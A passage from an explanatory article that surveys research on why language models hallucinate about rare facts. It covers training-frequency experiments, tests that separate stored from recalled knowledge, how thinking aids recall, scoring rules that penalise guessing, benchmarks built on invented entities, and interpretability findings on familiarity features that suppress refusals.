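These figures describe how much a model can hold when it has more to learn than it can store. They don't show that a fact needs 1,000 mentions, and there doesn't seem to be a fixed threshold for a single fact. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a model with a billion parameters through its training and tested it every 20,000 steps. The model did better on frequent facts overall, but it newly learned 8% of the facts that appeared in only one to ten passages between tests, and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than a thousand.

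Forgetting helps explain why models recall common facts better than rare ones. According to *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), each time a model trains on a fact, the probability it assigns to that fact rises a little, then fades as training continues on other text. If the fact appears often, its probability rises again before the previous gain has faded. If the fact is rare, the gain may fade almost completely before the next mention, so the timing of mentions could matter as well as their number.

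Recall also depends on whether a fact's wording varies in training. For *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model with four billion parameters twenty invented facts, one after another, and then asked about the first nineteen. The model got 2.9% of these questions right when it had learned each fact from one repeated statement, and 36.8% when it had learned them from varied examples. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes similar findings from pretraining, where seeing a fact in several phrasings greatly improves recall.

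In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model trained on a single version of each biography could memorise it word for word and still fail almost every question about it. Such a model has encoded, or stored, the fact but cannot recall it when asked. This could matter for people like Hanegraaf, a minor cyclist whose birthday probably appears in few places and few phrasings. Ten copies of one database entry may do much less to help a model recall the date than ten separate articles would.

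### Changing the share of singletons

Unlike the experiments above, those in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) test the link that Kalai and Vempala proved between singletons and the overall hallucination rate. Miao and Kearns built training sets with different shares of singletons from facts about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They gave each fact a random number of copies and drew 10,000 statements from the result. They could move the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how unevenly they distributed the copies.

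They used these statements to train bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it, and had each model write 10,000 statements. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false statements was about half the singleton rate, which is consistent with the theorem because its formula subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

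The slope of that line does not generalize, because a bigram model predicts a film's year from its genre alone and so will often get the year wrong even for a film that appears many times in training. Models that used more of the preceding text made fewer errors. Miao and Kearns found that the size of the effect varied with the model and the data, and they claim only that the three quantities are related. The design also does not isolate the effect of singletons. In a training set of fixed size, more singletons generally mean more different facts and fewer repetitions of each, and those changes could account for the higher error rate.

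In the second set of experiments, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned (further trained) two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2 on 10,000 invented biographies. All four models were small transformers, the type of neural network behind current assistants. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models learned faster, hallucinated less and answered more accurately when there were fewer singletons.

Repeating some of the examples reduced hallucination further. In one run, with a singleton rate of 27.65%, the researchers trained T5-Small normally for about two-thirds of the time and then showed it 5% of the examples ten times. Its hallucination rate dropped by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions about the biographies barely changed, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

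In the two GPT-2 models, by contrast, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. This makes the findings less useful in practice, since most current assistants are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5.

According to Miao and Kearns, repetition makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts. The model assigns these facts more probability, so it states them more often and produces fewer uncertain statements, among which true and false ones look alike. This helps when the model chooses its own subject, which is how they measured hallucination. Accuracy on direct questions did not improve, so repetition does little for someone who asks about a particular obscure person. They also warn that a model trained this way might keep bringing up the repeated facts.

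The paper's listed reviewers have the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala, so the two probably reviewed this test of their own theorem. They would know better than most whether the experiment matched their assumptions, but they also had a stake in the result.

### When unseen statements are sometimes true

If a model gives a birthday that was not in its training data, it will almost always be false, but some of the new scientific claims a model makes could be discoveries. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, on known materials. They then gave the models the properties of materials that had entered a public database after the models' knowledge cutoff, and asked for the exact chemical formula. They set the singleton rate in the fine-tuning sets,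 from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They did not search the models' pretraining data, although the paper's title might suggest that they did.

More singletons led to more correct formulas in both models. A second task, on edits to DNA sequences, gave the same result. In a test of gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same database snapshot as the training set, hallucinations rose along with discoveries. Some of the formulas counted as hallucinations may have been possible materials, because the test accepted only the formula on record.

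Kalai and Vempala assumed that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which means a model would make almost no discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead assume a frontier of plausible candidates. If each candidate has a chance *p* of being true, a model will on average produce *p*/(1 − *p*) discoveries for every hallucination on the frontier. That is one discovery per hallucination when *p* is 50%, and one for every nine hallucinations when *p* is 10%.

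They also addressed the difficulty in Miao and Kearns's design by building training sets with the same number of examples and the same number of chemical systems (combinations of elements), varying only how many of those systems appeared once. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate. Variety alone is therefore less likely to explain the effect, although they checked this for discoveries and not for false statements.

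The link weakened when models made three or five passes through the training data instead of one. Calibration became worse at high singleton rates, and extra singletons no longer produced more discoveries. We can therefore infer little about a model's output from the number of singletons in its training data unless we also know how many passes it made through that data.

### Old models, invented facts and open data

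The experiments include few of the rarest facts. Kandpal and colleagues discarded any question for which they found no relevant documents, because they suspected a linking error, and most of the trivia questions concerned facts with 100 to 100,000 documents. Their curve therefore provides very little evidence about facts that appear only once, though it provides a lot about facts of middling frequency. The studies that control frequency exactly use models with under a billion parameters, far smaller than current assistants.

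Allen-Zhu and Li chose almost every detail in their invented biographies at random, so a model could not infer it from anything else. A model could guess some details about a real person better than chance, because names are correlated with nationality and generation. On the other hand, the invented biographies never contradict one another, whereas web pages about real people often do.

Uzunoglu and colleagues used more recent and larger models, but OpenAI and Google have not published the text used to pretrain them. A combination of elements that appeared only once in the fine-tuning set may therefore have appeared thousands of times in pretraining.

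Outsiders cannot repeat Kandpal's count on models like these, but counts from open text may be a reasonable substitute. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of their five collections, and the rank correlations between collections were between 0.87 and 0.97. These are much higher than the correlation between page views and mentions in text, probably because they compare the same kind of count. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so Kandpal and colleagues estimated the counts by scaling up those from one open collection. Accuracy again rose with the number of documents, but they put this result in an appendix because they were unsure about the training data, the exact model sizes and whether OpenAI had fine-tuned the models.

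## Tests that compare well-known and obscure subjects

Researchers can test a finished model without seeing its training text. They rank subjects by a proxy for popularity, such as Wikipedia page views, ask similar questions about famous and obscure ones, and compare how often the model is wrong. This is less direct than counting documents, but it works on the assistants that people use.

### Early tests

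*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) introduced PopQA, a set of questions made by filling templates with facts from Wikidata, such as who directed a given film. Models did much better on popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun et al., 2024) divided subjects into three bands of popularity, and accuracy fell from the most popular band to the least.

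People may rarely ask about the subjects in a database, so *WildHallucinations* (2024) took 7,919 entities from real chatbot conversations and checked what models wrote about them. The models made more errors on entities without Wikipedia pages.

Results like these, and Kandpal's document counts, don't show whether a model that answers wrongly never stored the fact or stored it and could not produce it. Researchers typically took them as a sign that models lack the capacity to store rare facts.

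### Separating storage from recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tried to tell these two cases apart in finished models. Their test, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts, all from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One is about Love and Money, a Scottish band formed in 1985 by three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson.

To test whether a model has encoded this fact, the researchers give it the article's text up to just before Paterson's name and let it continue. The model might reasonably continue the text in another way, so a second version ends the same passage with a question asking for the bassist's name. The model responds to each version eight times. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers are right in at least one version.

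The recall test consists of four short questions, given without the passage. Two ask for the name of the bassist, and two ask the reverse, which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. In each pair, one question stays close to the article's wording and the other is closer to how a person might ask it. In the paper, the fact counts as known only if the model answers each of the four questions correctly more than half the time.

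Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call thinking or reasoning. Calderon and colleagues always tested encoding without thinking, because a model that thinks might work out a fact it had never stored. They tested recall both with and without thinking. Thirteen models produced more than four million graded answers, including some to multiple-choice versions of the four questions. The table gives results for six of the models as percentages of all the facts.

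| Model | Encoded | Encoded and recalled without thinking | Encoded and recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma3-27b | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3-1b | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

The paper's main result, shown in the first two rows, is that Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them without thinking and 11–12% even with thinking. Newer models do not always encode more facts, since GPT-5.2 had encoded slightly fewer than GPT-5.

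In the Gemma 3 family of open models, recall improved with size but remained poor. The smallest model recalled about 10% of the facts it had encoded, with or without thinking, and the largest about 59%. Calderon and colleagues argue that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve what it can recall, because the share of facts encoded but not recalled rose with size in this family. However, the larger models had also encoded far more facts that they could fail to recall.

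A model also needs to pass only one of two tests to count as having encoded a fact, but must pass on all four questions to count as knowing it. GPT-5 directly recalled about 65% of its encoded facts by the four-question standard, and 82.9% when only the two forward questions counted. Someone who asks an ordinary question in the same direction as the article will therefore get a wrong answer less often than the main result suggests.

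The encoding test might also overcount encoded facts, because the passages average 116 words and a strong model could sometimes guess the answer from them. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, and the smallest Gemma model's score of 14.3% suggests that the passages do not give most answers away, but a larger model would guess better.

Nearly all the recall failures in this test are wrong answers. The prompts asked for short answers, and the scores exclude the few responses in which a model declined or was too vague to grade. The test therefore measures how often a model is wrong when it answers, but not how often an assistant would have declined if given the option.

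All of the researchers work at Google, and one of Google's models, Gemini-2.5-Pro, wrote the questions and graded the answers. When they had GPT-5 grade a sample of 4,160 responses, it agreed with Gemini on 98.2%, so the grading is probably sound. But questions written by a Gemini model might still favour other Gemini models. Comparing popular and rare facts within one model avoids most of this problem.

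### Popular and rare pages

Calderon and colleagues compared Gemini-3-Pro's results on facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with its results on facts from the least-viewed fifth.

| | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |
| Encoded facts recalled with or without thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

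On the least-viewed pages, the model had failed to encode 5.5% of the facts and had encoded about another 35% that it could not recall directly. The recall gap was much larger than the encoding gap in 10 of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which had often failed to encode the rare facts.

The strongest models of early 2026 had stored nearly all the rare facts in this test but still got many of them wrong. This changes the usual account of the long tail without contradicting the older evidence, because Kandpal's models dated from 2022 or earlier and, like the small Gemma models, may well have lacked many rare facts.

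Thinking helped Gemini-3-Pro recall both rare and popular facts, but it reduced the failure rate by more percentage points for rare ones. Without thinking, the model failed on 36.7% of encoded rare facts and 15.4% of popular ones. With thinking, it failed on 16.6% and 4.1%. The gap shrank from 21.3 to 12.5 percentage points, but the failure rate for rare facts rose from 2.4 times the rate for popular ones to four times. Thinking therefore helps a user with an obscure question, but it makes a low error rate on popular subjects an even poorer guide to that user's risk.

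Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model recalls a fact best under conditions like those in which it learned the fact. This fits the training experiments in which models memorised a biography but could not answer questions about it. A new question about a popular fact will probably resemble one of the many settings in which that fact appears, whereas a rare fact may appear in only one or two.

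The reversed questions support this idea. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when questions followed the article's direction, but 74% when they were reversed. Earlier researchers called this weakness the reversal curse and often assumed that the model had learned the link in only one direction. But when Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, the reversed questions were no harder than the forward ones, so the models could recognise answers that they could not produce.

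In WikiProfile, the wording of a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. This is compatible with the finding that varied wording in training helps recall, because the training experiments varied the text a model learned from, while WikiProfile varied only the question. Both versions of the question came without the surrounding passage. That passage seems to help a great deal, but somebody asking about an obscure band is unlikely to have it.

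The difference between missing and inaccessible facts matters more to developers than to users, who get a false name either way. A developer might fix a missing fact by using more data or a larger model, and an inaccessible one by changing the post-training or letting the model think longer.

### How far a Wikipedia test reaches into the tail

The obscure subjects in WikiProfile, those in the bottom fifth by page views, still have their own Wikipedia pages, and each fact comes from the opening paragraph of an article. Calderon and colleagues also chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that even small models would have something to recall. The test is therefore unlikely to include facts as obscure as the title of Kalai's dissertation or a village plumber's telephone number.

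The checks on the questions probably removed obscure facts more often than well-known ones. The researchers discarded a fact if a model with web search found more than one answer to any of its questions or asked for clarification, which is reasonable because a test question needs one right answer. But obscure people often share names with others, and the few sources on them may disagree. Facts with these problems are among the least likely to pass the checks, even though they are among the easiest for a model to get wrong. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts and that their findings may not extend to other sources.

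Other tests have the same limit. For its closed-book questions, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) chose topics that had interested many users and required Wikipedia to support every answer. These choices make it likely that a model saw the fact in training, so a wrong answer is evidence about the model's memory. They also exclude most facts that were missing from the training text. The singleton theorem concerns those missing facts, so a model that stores nearly everything in WikiProfile does not contradict it.

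SimpleQA, a set of short questions that OpenAI released in 2024, covers even more obscure facts. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), people wrote the questions, and OpenAI used answers from its own earlier models to control the difficulty. A second person then answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues corrected the set and shortened it to 1,000 questions. They note that the answer to a niche question may be on very few websites. One question asks how many games Matija Radović appeared in for the Hofstra Pride, an American college basketball team, in the 2017–18 season (the answer is 25).

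Models do much worse on SimpleQA Verified than on WikiProfile. GPT-5 could recall 84% of the facts in WikiProfile with or without thinking, even though it had to pass all four questions on each fact. It got 50.9% of SimpleQA Verified right with a single answer per question. Gemini-2.5-Pro recalled about 80% of the facts in WikiProfile and got 55.3% of SimpleQA Verified right.

Some of that difference comes from how Haas and colleagues chose the questions. When they had to discard some, they preferred to keep those that three leading models had all answered wrongly. The low scores therefore overstate how often a model would be wrong about a typical obscure fact. The original set also covered topics unevenly, with 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Neither test is a random sample of what people want to know. WikiProfile's 95–98% would probably be much lower for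 a sample that included facts outside Wikipedia.

### What thinking does to recall

Thinking helps with arithmetic because a model can write down intermediate results, but it is less obvious why it should help a model remember a year. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by testing three models with thinking switched on and off, which kept each model's stored knowledge the same. The tests used SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 simpler questions built from templates, with up to 100 answers taken for each question. With thinking on, the models answered many more questions correctly at least once. For the open model Qwen3-32B, the number of such questions nearly doubled in some cases. The gain in accuracy on single answers, which are what users normally see, was often smaller.

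One reason thinking helps is that the extra text gives the model more computation before it answers. To show this, the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the template questions. In one case, the model without thinking dated Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame to 2019, but with the filler it gave the right year, 2018. On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

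The content of the thinking also matters. With thinking off, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then took the related facts from its thinking, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking off. This time it answered correctly. Across both sets of questions, lists of related facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length.

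A model that generates related facts while reasoning can also generate false ones. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the checked facts were true and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On the template questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

These comparisons overstate the effect of a false step, because hard questions produce both false steps and false answers. The researchers therefore compared different attempts at the same question. They plotted the share of right answers after false steps against the share after true ones and fitted a line, which had a slope of 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for the template questions. We would expect a slope below one if false steps made false answers more likely. But some questions had as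 few as ten attempts of one kind, and random error in the shares after true steps would flatten the line even if false steps had no effect. The false step could also be a symptom of weak memory for the subject rather than a cause of false answers. False steps plausibly cause some false answers, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Choosing attempts in which every checked fact was true would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. The checks relied on web search, so anyone able to do them could look up the answer instead. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to make such factually correct thinking more likely.

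Studies disagree about whether thinking reduces hallucination overall. Calderon and colleagues cite some that found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models and others that found better accuracy. Their own results may explain part of the disagreement. In models trained to think, such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, thinking made right answers more consistent. The three larger Gemma 3 models had no such training and thought only because they were prompted to. With thinking, they answered more questions correctly at least once but were less reliable from one attempt to the next. The model families differ in other ways too, so training may not fully explain these results.

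Thinking is also less useful for facts a model has not encoded. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. So thinking will probably help much less with the obscure facts WikiProfile leaves out. It might also make a false answer more convincing by surrounding it with related details, though neither study tested how readers respond.

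### Exact figures and dates

Questions about obscure subjects often ask for exact answers too, so a test has to separate obscurity from exactness to show which causes the errors. The birthday test kept the form of the answer the same and varied only how often people's names appeared. To find out whether exactness matters by itself, we need to ask about the same facts and vary how exact the answer must be.

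SimpleQA Verified comes close to this by accident. OpenAI's grading instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure in the reference answer. Haas and colleagues relaxed this for larger quantities, allowing a margin of about 1% for most numbers from 51 to 10,000 and about 5% above that. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282, so an answer of 8,333 would have been wrong under the old rule but is right under the new one.

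Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on the 1,073 questions then in the set rose from 56.5 to 58.4 when these margins were introduced. The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones. This model attempts nearly every question, so the two are almost equal, and the increase corresponds to about 20 more right answers. About 100 questions had gained a margin. If the margins explain the whole increase, the answers to roughly a fifth of those questions went from wrong to right, although the facts were as rare as before.

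The sample is small and comes from one model, and some of the errors are trivial. For example, when asked how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, a model answered 2,111,532, while the reference answer was 2,111,578. But the wrong figure looks as exact as the right one, so a reader can't tell from it whether the model is off by 46 visitors or by half a million.

The same is probably true of dates. GPT-4 gave the wrong birthday for Jacques Hanegraaf but the right year, so its answer would have been marked correct if the question had asked only for the year. In the original SimpleQA, 32.8% of questions asked for a date. Haas and colleagues rebalanced the answer types partly so that a particular weakness with dates would not distort the scores. But they report results by model, not by answer type, so their test does not establish that dates are harder than names.

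Other evidence on types of answer is weaker. *PAIRS* (2025), which describes a method for letting a model skip a search when it can answer from memory, states that models are less reliable on numbers, dates and counts. A rerun of its test without the numeric answers suggested that errors in those answers affected the results. But the numeric questions may also have been about rarer facts, and the comparison did not match the two groups for rarity.

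Accuracy may depend more on how many answers are plausible than on whether the answer is a number. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a small model, Phi-3-mini, on 1,385 questions from PopQA. When the system rejected all the documents it had found, the model had to rely on memory. It then got 73% of questions about countries right and 55% of those about sports, but none of those about authors, composers or directors. Countries are easier to guess, because there are only about 200 of them and the name of a person or place often hints at the right one. There are many thousands of film directors, and a film's title seldom hints at who directed it. The paper attributes the difference to what the model knows, but easier guessing could produce the same pattern. The comparison also does not control for rarity, and it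 comes from one small model.

These tests suggest that specificity matters apart from rarity, but they give no reliable estimate of how much. A better test would ask for the decade, year and exact date of each person's birth, for people at several levels of fame.

### Medical codes and the choice of proxy

One recent study seems to contradict this pattern. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on assigning codes from SNOMED CT, a large catalogue of clinical terms, to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. For example, the code for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, is 46621007. When the researchers marked the phrases for them, between 13.6% and 19.3% of the codes the models gave did not exist in the current American edition.

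The researchers then checked whether models invented codes more often for rare concepts. They used a commercial language-processing system to count how often each concept occurred in 100,000 discharge summaries and compared this count with the share of invented codes. Models invented codes slightly less often for more common concepts. The correlation of −0.04 was statistically significant but extremely weak, with frequency accounting for less than 0.2% of the variation. How often the exact phrase occurred made no significant difference.

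But a concept's frequency in discharge summaries is a poor proxy for how often its SNOMED code appears in training text. Summaries mention conditions and test results, usually without their codes. To learn a code, a model needs text that puts the code next to the concept's name, such as a copy of the catalogue or a web page about it. Counts of a subject's name alone had the same weakness in Kandpal's study.

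The phrases that most often led to invented codes support this explanation. They were mainly abbreviations for routine blood measurements, such as MCV (average red blood cell size) and WBC (white blood cell count). These are among the most common entries in hospital notes, but people who discuss blood tests on the web have little reason to quote a SNOMED code.

The study's correlation measure would also hide part of any relation. It used Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely points follow a straight line. In Kandpal's study, accuracy rose by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in documents, which is a curve when plotted against the raw count. If the counts of 6,000 concepts followed the simple power law described earlier and the hallucination rate depended only on the logarithm of the count, the correlation with the raw count would still be only about −0.34. Half of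 the concepts in the annotated summaries occurred no more than twice, so the measured share of invented codes for each was very noisy. These problems could make a moderate relation look weak, but they would probably not reduce a strong one to −0.04 unless the proxy was also poor.

Born and colleagues also count only nonexistent codes as hallucinations. A model that gives a real code for the wrong disease has also made a false claim, and these errors were more common. When the phrases were marked, 13.6% of Claude Opus's codes did not exist, and about 41% existed but were wrong. The correlation covers only the invented codes. Models may confuse rare concepts with similar ones more often than they confuse common concepts, but Born and colleagues do not report a correlation for these errors.

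Another result fits the idea that training frequency matters. SNOMED CT arranges concepts in a hierarchy from general to specific, and the models invented codes slightly more often for the specific ones, with a correlation of 0.09. Born and colleagues think the likely reason is that training data contain more examples of the general codes. If they are right, this correlation reflects rarity in training data, which the discharge summaries failed to measure. Both correlations are weak, though this one is stronger, and Born and colleagues did not count codes in any training text.

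The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system for assigning medical codes. They used that system to prepare the test data, and they acknowledge that this biases the accuracy comparison in the system's favour. The count of invented codes is more trustworthy, because anyone with the catalogue can check whether a code exists.

The study is therefore weak evidence that errors are unrelated to how rare a subject is in training text. It is better evidence that everyday familiarity is a poor guide to that rarity. A hospital that checked only the codes for unusual diseases would have missed many of the invented codes for ordinary blood tests.

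## Tests of whether models decline to answer when they do not know

A language model can decline to answer when it doesn't know a birthday or a medical code. Missing knowledge, or a failure to recall stored knowledge, leads to a hallucination only if the model answers anyway. Two models with the same knowledge can therefore hallucinate at very different rates, and a test that counts only correct answers won't show the difference.

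### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses 10 September when asked for a birthday it does not know. The guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while declining earns nothing, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses scores higher than one that declines.

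Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests do not directly cause hallucinations, but developers want high scores and so have a reason to build models that guess. The researchers doubt that a few extra hallucination tests would help while hundreds of established tests still reward guessing, and they want the scoring of the established tests changed. Their argument is plausible, but it is about incentives, and only evidence from inside the companies could show how much test scores shape training.

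Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses *L* points, a right answer still earns one, and declining earns zero. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). The model should answer only if this score is above zero, which requires *p* to be greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score for an answer with an 80% chance | Expected score for a random birthday |
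|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 | −8.97 |

An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth giving if the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, but not if it is 9. No single penalty suits every use, because a wrong answer does far more harm in a prescription than in a pub quiz.

The same threshold applies to a whole test. A model's total score is above zero only if it correctly answers more than *L*/(1 + *L*) of the questions it attempts.

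### Similar accuracy, different error rates

Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, using figures from the GPT-5 System Card, OpenAI's report on testing that model. The last four rows of the table can be calculated from the first three.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |
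| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 76% | 54% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −651 | −212 |

o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than the other model, but it also gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If the two models knew the same facts, o4-mini's 51 extra attempts produced two right answers and 49 wrong ones. They are different models, so this is only a rough estimate of the effect of guessing.

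GPT-5-thinking-mini was still not very cautious. More than half of the answers it gave were wrong, so even with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer it would have scored higher by declining every question. However, SimpleQA's questions do not mention a penalty, so a model has no information about how much an error will lower its score.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

In a *Nature* paper, Kalai and his co-authors tested whether models behave better when told how their answers will be scored. According to the notes to their code, *Reproducing the experiments*, they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four frontier models under different instructions about abstaining, some of which stated the penalty for a wrong answer. They marked the answers with SimpleQA's own grading prompt.

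The researchers also tried comparing two answers to the same question. A model that has learned a date will usually repeat it, whereas a model that makes one up will often give a different date the next time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Disagreement between the answers therefore suggests that the model should decline. The check roughly doubles the computing needed, and it cannot detect a false answer that the model gives consistently.

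Without this check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. These scores mean that fewer than 75% of each model's attempted answers were right when the penalty was 3, and fewer than 90% when it was 9, even though the prompt included the penalty for an error.

SimpleQA may understate how well the models' confidence matches their accuracy, because OpenAI picked its questions partly for difficulty. A model whose confidence is accurate on ordinary questions will tend to be overconfident on difficult ones. But questions about obscure subjects are also unusually difficult, so the result is still relevant to people who ask them. It suggests that users can't rely on an instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure".

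### Questions about things that do not exist

Any substantive answer to a question about something that does not exist is false. Testers therefore don't have to check whether it is true, as they would with an answer about something real but obscure. For a test based on this idea, Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, invented more than 62,000 terms and names from pieces of real ones. For example, they turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" and joined other fragments into "Battle for Wagner". They kept only those that never occur in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens.

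They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. They tested six small open models on the full set and 15 others, including two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models, on samples of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each response declined to answer. The hallucination rate here is the share of all responses that did not decline. The table gives this rate for invented names of events, works and places.

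| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked when | Asked where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 4% | 38% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 77% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8% | 16% | 36% |

GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, almost always identified invented names as invented when asked directly. When the question was worded as if the name were real, it gave a location for two-thirds of the names. These figures exclude responses it did not finish because it ran out of space while reasoning. The second result is worrying for obscure subjects because someone who asks when a minor battle took place will normally assume that it did.

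Jung and Gonen also tested models on real concepts, both common ones that occur at least 500 times in Dolma and rare ones that occur at most 15 times. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept set. The rates for invented concepts correlated more strongly with those for rare concepts (0.755) than with those for common ones (0.322). The wording of abstentions was also similar for rare and invented concepts, with responses that expressed uncertainty or requested context, for instance. For common concepts, the responses more often acknowledged that the thing existed but didn't give a date or place for it.

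These correlations support using invented names to study how willing a model is to answer questions about rare things. They do not show that the model declines equally often for invented names and rare things. They also do not measure its error rate on rare things, because an answer about a real concept may be true.

Some of the invented terms also have meanings that a model could reasonably infer, which makes the scoring somewhat unfair. For example, levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a model could sensibly explain "levamisole dermatitis" as skin inflammation caused by levamisole, but the test would count that answer as a hallucination. This matters less for dates and places, which nobody could infer from an invented name.

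A model can decline to answer a question and still say something false. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which a model had declined and checked the related claims that some of them made. Eleven of the 64 responses contained a falsehood.

Larger models were not reliably better at declining. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models generally declined more often up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion model hallucinated much more than the 14-billion one. Llama 3 70B gave a location for an invented name ten times as often as its smaller relative. Kalai and colleagues offer a possible reason. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline questions in it, but a model that has learned some must estimate whether it has learned enough to answer.

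### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Studies of models' internal workings suggest how a model can misjudge whether it knows an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many signals called features. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found some features that were active for names the model knew something about and others that were active for names it did not know. The same features distinguished known from unknown sports players, films, cities and songs.

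When the researchers then artificially strengthened the unknown-name feature, the assistant declined questions about people it knew. Strengthening the known-name feature made it answer questions about people it did not know. The features they had found in the base model also controlled the assistant's refusals, which suggests that post-training made use of a familiarity signal that had already formed in pretraining.

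In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead to a refusal, which are active by default and are suppressed by familiar names. When asked which sport each person played, the model answered basketball for Michael Jordan but declined to answer for Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, the model made up a sport for Batkin.

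The same mechanism can fail without interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. This was probably because his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall any of his papers.

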